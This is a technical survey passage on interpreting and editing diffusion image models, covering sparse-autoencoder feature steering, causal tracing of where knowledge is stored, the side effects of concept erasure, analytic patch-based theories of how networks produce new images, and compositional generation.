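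Adding objects also depended on the scene. The researchers took 20 units that produce doors and set them to the same high value at one position in pictures of churches. On a building, this produced a door whose size, angle and material suited the wall. It worked best where the picture already had a window or bricks. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree, because later layers overrode the change. Knowing which units produce doors was therefore not enough to predict whether a door would appear.

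Some edits improved the pictures. People spent about ten minutes picking 20 units that were most active in pictures with obvious flaws. After the researchers switched these units off, judges found the new picture more realistic in 72.4 per cent of comparisons. Switching off 20 random units gave 49.9 per cent, about the same as guessing.

### Splitting activations into features

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so editing it to change one can also affect the others. One explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units. A space of 1,280 dimensions can have at most 1,280 directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. If each feature has its own direction and only a few are active at once, they interfere very little.

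A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover such features. It approximates an activation vector h as a sum:

h ≈ b + s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₙfₙ

Each f is a fixed feature vector, each s is the strength of that feature for this input, and b is a constant. A common version of the autoencoder keeps only the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the feature vectors and the encoder that computes the strengths to make the sum as close to h as possible. Training doesn't name the features, so researchers must infer what each one means from the pictures in which it is most active. *CASL* (2026) adds a stage that uses labels to match features with concepts that people have chosen.

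Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained sparse autoencoders on four blocks of layers in SDXL-Turbo, with 5,120 features for each block. In the block that most affects composition, pictures that strongly activated the same feature had an average CLIP similarity of 0.76, compared with 0.65 for pictures that activated the same ordinary unit and 0.57 for random pictures. The features were therefore more consistent in meaning than the units.

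To turn on a feature in part of a picture, the researchers add a multiple of its vector to the activations there:

h′ = h + A · f

The number A sets the strength at each position. The researchers add the vector to the original activations instead of editing the autoencoder's approximation, because the approximation loses information.

They tested this by moving features between two runs that started from the same noise. One prompt might ask for a cute bunny with big eyes and the other for a pig. They would then add the features most characteristic of the pig to the bunny's run and subtract those most characteristic of the bunny. The test covered 296 pairs of prompts and nine kinds of edit. For every kind except deleting an object, moving features brought the picture closer to the second prompt than moving ordinary units did, for the same amount of visual change.

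Using features also worked better than copying the whole difference in activations between the two runs, but Surkov and colleagues call that simpler method "highly effective". Much of the success may therefore come from copying activations from the right place in a matching run, which does not require an autoencoder.

The useful features for changing objects were mostly in one block, and those for changing colour, material, background or style were mostly in another. Edits in the second of these blocks, the style block, were also more local. Strengthening a feature there changed pixels by 99 on average where the feature was active and by 35 where it was not, on a scale that runs to 765. In the composition block, the figures were 129 and 106, so an edit changed the rest of the picture almost as much as its target. (The published table has the labels for the two areas the other way round, but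 the accompanying text supports this reading.)

Deleting an object sometimes only moved it to another part of the picture. Guidance caused another failure in the standard SDXL model. A "tiger texture" feature worked when the researchers added it only to the denoiser's run with the prompt. When they also added it to the run without the prompt, no tiger texture appeared, even at twice the strength.

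The guidance formula suggests why. Suppose the feature shifts the denoiser's estimate by d. The combined estimate then shifts as follows:

| Where the feature is added | Shift with guidance strength w | Shift when w = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both runs | (1 + w)d − wd = d | d |
| Only the run with the prompt | (1 + w)d | 5d |
| Added with the prompt, subtracted without it | (1 + 2w)d | 9d |

Guidance therefore does not amplify a change that is the same in both runs. The researchers got the best results by adding the feature in the run with the prompt and subtracting it in the run without the prompt.

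### The same edit at different steps

Surkov and colleagues trained their autoencoders on pictures that SDXL-Turbo made in one step, but the features also worked in the standard SDXL model over 25 steps. With 25 steps, they could change the same feature at different times. They added the tiger texture to a pirate's face for the whole run, from a later step onwards, or for only five steps.

Edits that began at the first step changed the picture most, and those that began later preserved more of the original. Features in the style block began to take effect later than those in the composition block. The evidence is a set of example pictures, without success rates.

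In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) measured the effect of timing in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained separate autoencoders for the beginning, middle and end of a 50-step run, and labelled each feature with the objects it overlapped in finished pictures.

In one test, they tried to confine an object, such as a dog or a book, to a chosen quarter of the picture. They added the object's features there and subtracted them everywhere else. In another, they added a feature for cartoons, paintings or beach scenes across the whole picture, using 1,000 prompts. The last column gives the visual difference from the original, as measured by LPIPS:

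| Stage of the edit | Object in the chosen quarter | Picture closer to the chosen style | Visual change from the style edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

Random placement would succeed 25 per cent of the time, so late edits had no useful effect on position. This fits the evidence from critical windows that a model determines the layout early.

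The style figures need more caution because any increase in CLIP similarity to the style, however small, counted as a success. Middle edits raised the similarity from about 0.20 by an average of 0.021, while early and late edits raised it by 0.007 and 0.006. In the examples, early style edits rearranged the scene without giving it the style, and late ones changed only fine texture.

The placement edits differed in strength and features as well as timing. Their strength was set to 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 in the late stage. Each stage had its own autoencoder, so the researchers matched features between stages by meaning, and the matched features were similar but not identical. A stronger edit in the middle stage might have moved more objects, but the middle edits were already strong enough to distort pictures. One of them left a large book where it was and turned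 a teacup in the chosen quarter into a second book.

Tinaz and colleagues think they needed such strong early edits partly because the U-Net has skip connections, which carry activations straight from its shrinking half to its expanding half. Some information therefore bypasses an edit in the middle. Diffusion transformers such as FLUX do not have these two halves, and *D-Scope* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to steer models of this type.

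Edits to transformers may still have to cover many layers. Surkov and colleagues learned features from layer 18 of FLUX-schnell and got good results by adding a feature's vector to the output of that layer and every later one. Edits can also still have side effects. The edits to FLUX.1 that helped Mazur and colleagues produce white stop signs also made some objects unrecognisable.

Even a successful edit can make the picture fit its prompt less well. When Prakash and colleagues added spectacles to pictures from SDXL-Turbo, the edit that worked best for Jack Sparrow lowered the picture's match to its prompt, as measured by CLIP, from 0.32 to 0.25. Edits in the other two parts of the network left the match almost unchanged.

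### Does finding a concept show where to edit it?

Finding where a model represents something does not always show where to change it. Tinaz and colleagues could use activations from the first step to predict the outlines of objects in the finished picture, with an average overlap of about 26 per cent. The model's own estimate of the picture showed nothing recognisable at that point. Their predictions were much better by the middle of the run and remained good at the end.

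Placement edits, by contrast, worked when the layout was hardest to read from the activations and failed when it was easiest. The layout is easy to read from late activations because the noisy picture already contains it, but by then too few steps are left to move anything.

Many features in SDXL-Turbo's middle block had clear meanings, such as the lower part of a face or people in the background, but changing them had only subtle effects on the image.

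In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried to find where Stable Diffusion stores information about styles, objects, colours and actions. Their method, causal tracing, compares three runs. The first uses an ordinary prompt, such as one that names Van Gogh. In the second, the researchers add noise to the vector for the name, so the style disappears. In the third, they keep the noise but copy one layer's activations from the first run. If the style returns, that layer can carry information about it.

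Many layers in the U-Net passed this test, and which ones passed depended on the kind of knowledge. The first self-attention layer, in which image positions attend to one another, could restore a style but not an object. Cross-attention layers mostly failed.

In the CLIP text encoder, only the first self-attention layer passed the test, at the last token of the subject's name. In this case, knowing the location did help the researchers edit the model. They could remove a style or object in less than a second by changing that layer's weights, with results comparable to those of much slower methods.

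That finding did not extend to SDXL or DeepFloyd. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found no single place of this kind in the text encoders of either model. SDXL combines two CLIP encoders, and DeepFloyd uses T5. Causal tracing did not find any important layers in DeepFloyd's U-Net either.

The researchers then tried a different test, giving a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a prompt without the artist's name and every other layer the original prompt. If the style disappeared, those few layers controlled it.

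Two layers were enough in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and three to five of the 70 cross-attention layers were enough in SDXL. In DeepFloyd, the location depended on the prompt. The layers that controlled who appeared as "The British Monarch" started at layer 6, while those for "The President of the United States" started at layer 12. In most of the models, the researchers could remove styles and objects or update facts by changing the weights in the layers they found.

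The two studies seem to disagree about cross-attention in Stable Diffusion 1.5, because these layers could not restore a style but could remove one. Both results can be true. Suppose a style appears whenever the contributions to it add up to at least 5. Two cross-attention layers contribute 3 each and the rest of the network contributes 4:

| Test | Total contribution | Does the style appear? |
|---|---|---|
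| Nothing changed | 10 | Yes |
| Everything disrupted, one cross-attention layer restored | 3 | No |
| One cross-attention layer changed | 7 | Yes |
| Both cross-attention layers changed | 4 | No |

Restoring or changing one layer at a time would suggest that cross-attention doesn't matter. The effect appears only when both layers change together. Nobody has shown that Stable Diffusion's layers add up in this way, but the example illustrates why the "location" of a concept can depend on the test. Changing the prompt in a few layers is the more useful test for an editor because it is already a trial edit.

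*Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) extends the search to several diffusion transformers and many kinds of knowledge. It reports that fine-tuning only the blocks it locates improves results on the intended task and disturbs unrelated behaviour less. Locating knowledge can therefore guide edits to transformers too, but the most obvious location may be wrong. In Qwen-Image, the heads that attended most to the prompt's words were not the ones that could turn an apple into a banana.

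### Erasing a concept from the weights

Developers use concept erasure to stop a model from generating things like explicit content, trademarked characters or a living artist's style. Some methods fine-tune the model. Others calculate new weights directly so that the unwanted word has the same effect as a neutral one. These are often the weights in the cross-attention matrices that turn word vectors into keys and values.

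Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, built a test called SEE to find out what else changes. It has 5,056 prompts, made by combining 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials, as in "a small red wooden car". They applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, generated four pictures for each prompt and used CLIP and three models that answer questions about images to check the results. These are the CLIP figures:

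| Method | Erased concepts still drawn | Other concepts drawn correctly | Attribute on the wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 92.7% | 92.2% | 35.0% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% | 52.1% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% | 57.3% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% | 58.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% | 60.0% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% | 60.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% | 61.1% |

Even UCE, the method that preserved the most, lost about a quarter of the model's accuracy on concepts it was supposed to keep. The figures from the other three judges were similar. Accuracy fell most on concepts close in meaning to the erased one. In one example, a model that could no longer draw a blue couch also failed to draw a blue chair.

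The last column comes from prompts that name the erased object with an attribute and then a second object, such as a wooden bench and a bird. After the researchers erased "bench", the model drew a wooden bird. The word "wooden" no longer had an object to describe, and its attention map moved from the bench to the bird. The map alone does not establish the cause, but the mistake became more common under all six erasure methods. The unedited model already made it in about a third of cases.

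A concept that seems to have disappeared may also persist inside the model, as Saha and colleagues found.

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) tests how erasing one concept from a model affects related concepts. Its benchmark, EraseBench, covers more than 100 concepts, grouped by how they are related. Models edited to erase "koala" could no longer accurately draw a tree kangaroo, another furry marsupial that lives in trees. Erasing the painter Degas also changed pictures in the style of Mary Cassatt, a fellow Impressionist.

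The table shows how often CLIP recognised the requested object or style. "Paired things" are concepts that people often mention together, such as the sun and moon, where the researchers erased one and asked for the other:

| Method | Erased objects | Similar objects | Similar artists | Paired things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 86.5% | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
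| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% |

UCE did the least damage but erased objects the least thoroughly, and CLIP still recognised the erased object in 42 per cent of pictures. Receler and AdvUnlearn erased objects the most thoroughly, but the model also lost more than half of its accuracy on similar artists. More thorough erasure does not always bring more damage, because in SEE, UCE both erased more and preserved more than ESD and SPM.

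The damage depends heavily on the test. UCE lost only 2 percentage points on similar objects in EraseBench, compared with 25 on other concepts in SEE, although both tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and CLIP. Part of the reason may be that EraseBench left out concepts that models consistently drew poorly, while SEE's prompts include odd combinations such as wooden cars. The range of 53 to 67 per cent is therefore not a general estimate of the effect of erasure.

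Recognition scores also don't detect a loss of quality. After the researchers erased "cat", a model trained on human ratings scored pictures of related concepts at 72 to 75 for freedom from visual flaws, down from 88. In a study of 11 people, participants also preferred the unedited model's pictures of concepts the researchers had not erased.

### Why neighbouring concepts suffer

Amara and colleagues attribute the damage to entanglement between concepts. Koalas and tree kangaroos both have fur, round ears and branches around them, so a model can lower its denoising error on both by using some of the same features and weights. An edit that disables those weights for one animal also disables them for the other.

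A single weight matrix W shows how this works. Suppose W turns the vector a, for "koala", into a value that the image model uses. To erase koalas, an editor wants to shift that value by d, so that it matches the value for something neutral. The smallest change to the matrix that does this is

ΔW = d aᵀ / (a · a)

The same matrix also processes the vector b, for "tree kangaroo", whose value now shifts by

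ΔW b = d (a · b) / (a · a)

If the two vectors have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.8, the tree kangaroo's value shifts 80 per cent as much as the koala's, and in the same direction. For a teapot with a similarity of 0.1, the shift is 10 per cent of the koala's. This matches SEE's finding that closer concepts are damaged more. Fine-tuning does not follow this formula, but it also changes weights that many concepts share.

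The editor could require the tree kangaroo's value to stay the same. The change can then use only the part of the koala's vector at right angles to the tree kangaroo's. If the two vectors have a similarity of 0.8, that part is 0.6 times as long as the full vector, so the change to the matrix has to be about 1.7 times as large. As a result, any other concept that lies partly in that direction shifts more. When a model has more features than dimensions, as in superposition, an editor can't protect every concept this way.

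Amara and colleagues tried protecting neighbours. When they erased "cat", they added "tiger", "panther" and other similar animals, one at a time, to the list of concepts to preserve. The model drew these animals better than it did without the protection, though still with more distortions than the unedited model. Protecting unrelated concepts, such as a house or a boat, did not prevent the distortions. As the list of similar animals grew, cats began to reappear.

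## When can a response be worked out in advance?

Researchers can predict the pictures some diffusion models will produce, but only in restricted settings. For small convolutional models, a formula closely predicts the picture from the starting noise and the training images. Researchers have also worked out when a model can satisfy two conditions at once, and when its hidden concepts are the only ones that fit the data. Large text-to-image models break some of the assumptions behind these results, and nobody has shown that they meet the rest.

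### Why the best denoiser would only copy

A training set is a finite list of images, x₁ to x_N. If a denoiser receives the noisy image z = αx + σε, the estimate with the smallest average error on that list is

x̂ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_Nx_N, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖z − αxᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

The weights sum to one and are largest for the training images that z most resembles. Each denoising step moves the picture towards those images, which raises their weights at the next step. Eventually one image has nearly all the weight, and the finished picture is a copy of it.

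This denoiser is perfect only for the training set, whereas one that was perfect for all photographs of the same kind would produce new ones. Real networks also produce new pictures, so they must fall short of their training objective in a useful way. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, traced this shortfall to two properties of convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across the whole image.

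The first property is locality, which means that the network's estimate for a pixel depends only on a patch of the noisy image around that pixel. The second is shift symmetry (formally, translation equivariance), which means that if the input moves three pixels to the left, so does the output. A network with this symmetry has no direct information about where in the picture a patch lies.

Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best possible denoiser that has both properties. At pixel p, its estimate is

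x̂(p) = Σ wⱼcⱼ, with wⱼ proportional to exp(−‖z_p − αqⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Here z_p is the noisy patch around p, qⱼ is a patch from any position in any training image, and cⱼ is its centre pixel. The formula has the same form as before, but the comparison is now separate for each pixel. The top of a picture can follow one training image while the bottom follows another, so the result is a mosaic of training patches.

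### Two training images, many pictures

In Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example, the training set contains one black image and one white image, and the patches are 3 × 3 pixels. Let black be −1 and white be 1. If the nine noisy values in a patch add up to S, the formula gives the white patch a weight of

1 / (1 + exp(−2αS/σ²))

Suppose S is 0.9 and signal and noise are equally strong, so α² = σ² = 0.5. The white patch gets a weight of 0.93 and the black patch gets 0.07, so the estimate for the central pixel is 0.93 − 0.07 = 0.86. The pixel moves towards white, regardless of the rest of the image.

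At the end, every pixel is black or white and matches the majority of the 3 × 3 patch around it. A single white dot can't appear on a black background, but a white stripe two pixels wide can, because each of its pixels has six white pixels in its patch. The perfect denoiser for this training set would produce only the two original images, while the number of images the local denoiser can produce grows exponentially with the size of the canvas.

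Patches are also much easier to cover with examples than whole images. A 28 × 28 grid of black and white pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible patterns, but a 5 × 5 patch has only about 34 million. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) uses this reduction to extend the theory to models that choose each part of an image from a fixed set of values. The explanation is weaker when the training set is small and the patches are large or have many possible values.

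### How well the formula predicts a network

To apply the formula to a real network, Kamb and Ganguli needed a patch size for each noise level. They measured it in the trained network and found that it shrinks as denoising proceeds. The prediction therefore uses the training images and the measured patch sizes, but does not use the network's weights directly.

They then gave the same starting noise to the formula and to networks trained on four collections of small images. They measured agreement with r², the share of the variation in pixel values that the prediction accounts for. It is 1 for a perfect prediction and falls below 0 if the prediction is worse than a constant. These are the median values:

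| Training images | ResNet | U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Celebrity faces (CelebA) | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The paper's abstract gives slightly higher figures for some collections. For the U-Net trained on faces, the researchers used a version of the formula without shift symmetry, in which a patch can match only training patches from the same position. This version fits the U-Net better, probably because eyes and mouths appear in similar places in all the photographs and the U-Net uses enough of the image to infer each pixel's position.

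The formula also predicts mistakes. Networks trained on clothing sometimes produced trousers with three legs or shirts with three arms, and the formula produced the same extra limbs from the same noise. Late in denoising, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can turn into a leg regardless of how many legs are already there.

The formula also predicted the result of a change to the network. Convolutional networks usually surround an image with zeros, which helps them locate its edges. When the researchers made the image wrap around instead, networks trained on digits produced more texture and fewer recognisable digits, and the formula's images changed in the same way.

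### Adding attention

Self-attention breaks the locality assumption because every image position can draw on every other. Kamb and Ganguli applied their formula, unchanged, to a published U-Net with self-attention trained on CIFAR-10. Across 100 pictures, the median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the formula that copies training images.

In the largest group of pictures, the network seemed to form a coherent object from the predicted mosaic, often by separating it from a smoother background. In other pictures, it drew a clear object that looked little like the prediction. The local formula predicts much of the broad pattern of colour and shape, but it is less reliable at predicting what the picture shows, which is usually what a user wants to know.

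### Does locality come from the network or the data?

Kamb and Ganguli derived locality from the small filters of convolutional networks. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that it comes from the training images. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, so a pixel's neighbours are the most useful for removing its noise. The best linear denoiser, which has no convolutions, also relies mainly on nearby pixels. On specialised collections of images, the pattern of useful pixels can be very different.

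This would explain why networks with and without convolutions often draw similar pictures from the same noise. But data alone can't explain an experiment by Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*. They trained variants of a U-Net on the same 1,000 faces and started each from the same noise:

| Version of the U-Net | What it drew |
|---|---|
| Standard, with three shrinking stages | New, fairly realistic faces |
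| Four shrinking stages | Mostly copies of training images |
| Two shrinking stages | Distorted faces |
| Fewer channels | Blurred faces |
| Image wraps around at the edges | Faces that ignore position |

The last two versions used patches of the same size as the standard one, so patch size doesn't explain the differences either.

The result seems to conflict with the finding by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues that very different networks made matching pictures on CIFAR-10. The small dataset may be part of the reason. With only 1,000 faces, a network can memorise the whole set or miss much of its structure, and a small change in design may determine which happens. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) attributes a model's ability to produce new images to both the functions its network can represent and the statistics it learns from the data.

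### Testing the formulas on stronger networks

The match is less close on other networks. Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, reimplemented several formulas and compared their pictures with those of a published diffusion network, using 1,000 samples of starting noise. The table gives r² for three collections:

| Method of prediction | CIFAR-10 | Human faces | Animal faces |
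|---|---|---|---|
| Copying formula | −0.14 | 0.06 | −0.23 |
| Best linear denoiser | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Kamb and Ganguli, patches from anywhere | 0.66 | – | – |
| Kamb and Ganguli, patches from the same position | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Niedoba and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| A second trained network | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

The linear denoiser uses only the average image and the covariance between pixels, yet it beat Kamb and Ganguli's formulas on all three collections. Its pictures are oversaturated, but getting large areas of colour right raises r² a lot. The patch formulas capture the overall structure but produce artefacts and incoherent objects. The best of them also partly imitates a network, because Niedoba and colleagues tuned it to match one and added pictures from a diffusion model to its source images. Another trained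 network still predicts a network's output much better than any formula does.

Attention can't account for all of the drop from 0.90. *Fast and Scalable Analytical Diffusion* (Shang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared Kamb and Ganguli's formula with a U-Net with its attention layers removed, and obtained an r² of only 0.41 on CIFAR-10. Differences in the network, the number of denoising steps or the choice of patch sizes may have contributed to the lower figure. Kamb and Ganguli's figures are therefore good evidence about the networks they trained, but not about convolutional diffusion models in general.

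Shang and colleagues also extended this kind of formula to ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection, at 64 × 64 pixels. They saved time by comparing the noisy image at each step with only a well-chosen subset of the training images. With 100 steps, r² was 0.51 without class labels and 0.58 with them.

A class label is the closest thing to a prompt in these studies. One simple way to predict the effect of changing the label is to keep the noise the same and replace the patches from the old class with patches from the new one. Shang and colleagues scored the pictures for each class, but not the change from one label to another. Predicting the response to a sentence is harder, because a new combination of words may have no matching training images.

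### Combining two conditions

A model can sometimes draw a new combination by adding up what it learned about each part. Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, studied a common way to do this. Suppose ε₁ is the noise estimate under the first condition, ε₂ is the estimate under the second, and ε_b is the estimate for a shared background. At every step, the sampler uses

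ε_b + (ε₁ − ε_b) + (ε₂ − ε_b)

Guidance also adds the difference between two estimates. Here there are two such differences, and each counts once. For noise-free images, the formula corresponds to the distribution

p(x) ∝ p₁(x) · p₂(x) / p_b(x)

The training images may not include any example of the combination, so Bradley and colleagues had to define what counts as success. They call the result a projective composition if it matches each original distribution in the respect we want to keep from it. For example, an oil painting of a particular dog should match photographs of that dog in content and a collection of oil paintings in style.

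The method provably works if the pixels divide into separate groups, one for each condition and one for everything else, that vary independently in the background distribution. Each condition must change only its own group's distribution and keep that group independent of the rest. Ordinary diffusion sampling then gives each condition's group exactly the distribution it has under that condition alone.

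An example is a scene with room for one object on the left and one on the right. In the first case, each side has an object in 10 per cent of background scenes, independently of the other, so both objects appear in 1 per cent. The "left" condition raises the chance of an object on the left to 90 per cent and leaves the right at 10 per cent, and the "right" condition does the reverse. Under either condition, both objects appear in 9 per cent of scenes. Multiplying these two probabilities and dividing by the background probability gives 0.09 × 0.09 / 0.01 = 0.81, which equals 0.9 × 0.9, the chance of both objects if each independently has a 90 per cent chance.

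In the second case, almost every background scene has exactly one object. The "left" condition gives a lone object on the left 97 per cent of the time and each of the other three possibilities 1 per cent of the time. The "right" condition mirrors it. The sides are no longer independent, because an object on one side nearly always means an empty space on the other. The table shows the result after rescaling the probabilities to add up to 100 per cent:

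| Scene | First background | First combination | Second background | Second combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects on both sides | 1% | 81% | 1% | 17% |
| Left only | 9% | 9% | 49% | 33% |
| Right only | 9% | 9% | 49% | 33% |
| Neither | 81% | 1% | 1% | 17% |

In the second case, asking for both objects is as likely to produce an empty scene as a scene with two objects.

Bradley and colleagues found similar behaviour in CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn scenes with simple solid shapes. They trained models to draw one object at a chosen place, then combined up to nine places. With an empty scene as the background, the method placed several objects correctly but got worse as they added more, probably because shadows and overlaps break the independence condition. With the same conditions but one object in a random place as the background, the method failed and often drew no objects.

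### Colours, animals and hats

The same condition can apply to colour channels instead of regions. In the CLEVR scenes, yellow objects combined successfully with blue, cyan and magenta ones but not with brown, grey, green or red ones. Yellow differs from the grey background mainly in the blue channel. Blue, cyan and magenta objects nearly match the background in that channel, so the two conditions hardly compete. It would be hard to guess from the words "yellow" and "green" that these objects fail to combine.

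In SDXL, combining "photo of a dog" with "photo, with red hat" worked as intended, but combining "photo of a dog" with "photo of a horse" gave strange results. The dog and the horse both determine the subject of the picture, whereas the hat can vary separately from the subject. These single examples illustrate the theory but don't test how often it is right.

Style and content affect the same pixels, but they may be separate in some other description of the image. The researchers proved that the combined distribution is correct if some smooth, reversible transformation turns the image into features that meet the independence condition, even if nobody knows what those features are.

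However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the sampler can reach that distribution. Diffusion adds noise to pixels, which can mix features that were separate in the clean image. Ordinary sampling is guaranteed to work only for transformations that preserve distances and angles. For example, yellow and green should combine according to the general theorem, but neither ordinary sampling nor a more elaborate sampler combined them.

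### When one model learns to combine conditions

A text-to-image model usually receives the whole prompt at once, so the user doesn't add up separate estimates. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) examines when a single model learns the same kind of structure by itself. Bradley calls this structure a local conditional score, meaning that the estimate for each pixel depends only on certain other pixels and on the few conditions that concern it. The paper proves that a distribution divides into independent parts, each controlled by one condition, exactly when its score has a matching local structure.

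Three models had the same design and the same training images, each with one to three CLEVR objects, but received the positions in different ways. One got a grid that marked every object, another got a grid that marked only one object chosen at random, and the third got a list of coordinates. Bradley then asked for more objects. The table shows the largest number up to which each model at least sometimes succeeded:

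| Objects in training images | Grid, all marked | Grid, one marked | List | Grid, one marked, with enforced locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 1 to 5 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

As with the two text encoders that learned spatial relations, the form of the input changed what the model could do beyond its training examples. In the model that reached seven objects, the estimate near each position responded mainly to the condition for that position. In the two unsuccessful models, the estimates did not respond to the nearby condition or responded to distant ones. This difference appeared at high noise levels, where the model determines the layout. At low noise levels, the estimates in all three models depended on nearby pixels and very little on the conditions.

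The last column gives stronger evidence than this correlation does. Bradley rebuilt the unsuccessful grid model so that distant conditions could not affect a pixel, and trained it on the same data. This raised its limit from two objects to nine, and enforcing locality in the list model raised that model's limit from three to nine. Locality is therefore a cause of success in these simple scenes, and an experimenter can measure it before asking for more objects.

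SDXL shows little of this structure in its pixels. When the prompt called for a dog, a horse and a cat from left to right, each word affected different parts of the picture almost equally, and the model rarely put all three animals in the right places.

Bradley also looked for separate concepts in SDXL's internal activations, using 24 prompts about animals, art styles, foods and accessories. If concepts are fully separate, the changes they cause in the activations should be at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0. The average similarity was 0.41 to 0.47 within a category and 0.27 to 0.33 between categories. On average, an animal and an art style therefore overlap less than two animals do, which fits the success of combinations such as a dog in oil paint. But they still overlap substantially, and even a similarity of 0 would not prove that the concepts combine correctly. Bradley calls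 the SDXL results only suggestive.

### Can hidden concepts be recovered uniquely?

Predicting the effect of an internal edit requires knowing what each hidden feature controls. But several different sets of hidden features may fit the same data, much as the causal hierarchy theorem limits what can be learned about causes from data. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) surveys attempts to solve this problem.

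Suppose that each picture depends on two hidden numbers, b for brightness and w for warmth of colour. They are independent and have the same bell-shaped distribution. Now define

u = (b + w)/√2 and v = (b − w)/√2

These new numbers are also independent and have the same distribution. A picture that is a weighted sum of b and w plus noise is also a weighted sum of u and v plus the same noise, so the two descriptions fit any collection of pictures equally well. But raising u by 1 raises both brightness and warmth by 0.71. A researcher who recovered u and v could reproduce the data perfectly and still have no control that changes only brightness.

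Extra assumptions can rule out the unwanted description. One is that each hidden factor has at least two anchor features, which are measurements that depend on that factor alone. If two pixels vary only with brightness and two others only with warmth, a description in terms of u and v fails, because all four pixels would depend on both. Another assumption is that the hidden factors are independent and their distributions are not bell-shaped. Data from interventions, such as images of cells before and after researchers switch off a gene, can also help.

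The features are identifiable when the assumptions leave only one answer, ignoring differences that don't matter, such as the order of the features or the scale used for brightness.

### Causal minimality in text-to-image models

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) proved an identifiability result for concepts at several levels, such as a bicycle and its parts. (This is not the group that measured conditional mutual information.) In their model, the high-level concept depends on the low-level ones, because wheels, a frame and handlebars count as a bicycle only in the right arrangement. Choosing "bicycle" therefore selects arrangements in which the parts fit together.

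Their principle is causal minimality, which prefers the simplest causal model that fits the data. The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The image contains all the information about the hidden concepts, and the relationships between levels are smooth.
- Changes to a higher-level concept affect its parts in enough different ways to tell them apart.
- The links between levels are sparse. For each part, there must be a group of higher-level concepts that have only that part in common.
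- The learned model reproduces the distribution of images exactly and has no more links to each concept than the true one.

Suppose "tiger" depends on stripes and claws, and "zebra" depends on stripes and hooves. Stripes are the only part they share, so the sparsity condition holds for stripes. But if knights and horses always appear together in the pictures, a model will learn them as a single concept, and more pictures of the same kind won't separate them.

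Under these assumptions, each learned concept corresponds to exactly one true concept, though the concepts may be listed in a different order and scaled differently. This strong conclusion depends on facts about the true concepts that nobody can check directly in a collection of photographs.

The researchers then looked for a hierarchy in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1-schnell. They trained sparse autoencoders at three noise levels and linked the autoencoders' features using a method for discovering causal graphs. In one example, a feature at high noise covered a cat's whole face, and features at low noise covered its eyes and mouth. Changing the face feature altered the entire face and the pattern of the fur, while changing an eye feature altered only the eyes.

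A larger test in Stable Diffusion 1.4 supports this order. The researchers generated pictures from 10,000 COCO prompts and switched off the most active feature at one noise level at a time. The average visual difference, measured by LPIPS, was 0.220 at high noise, 0.020 in the middle and 0.002 at low noise. Someone who knows a feature's noise level can therefore roughly predict how much switching it off will change the picture.

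They also suppressed nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4 by changing features at a suitable noise level. On one set of prompts designed to produce nudity, the rate at which a detector found it fell from 98.7 to 0.7 per cent. Pictures made from ordinary prompts matched those prompts at least as well as before. Kong, Xie and colleagues report the best results on every benchmark, but in their own figures other methods did better on two of them. Ordinary prompts are also a weak test of damage to closely related concepts, which suffered most in the tests of concept erasure.

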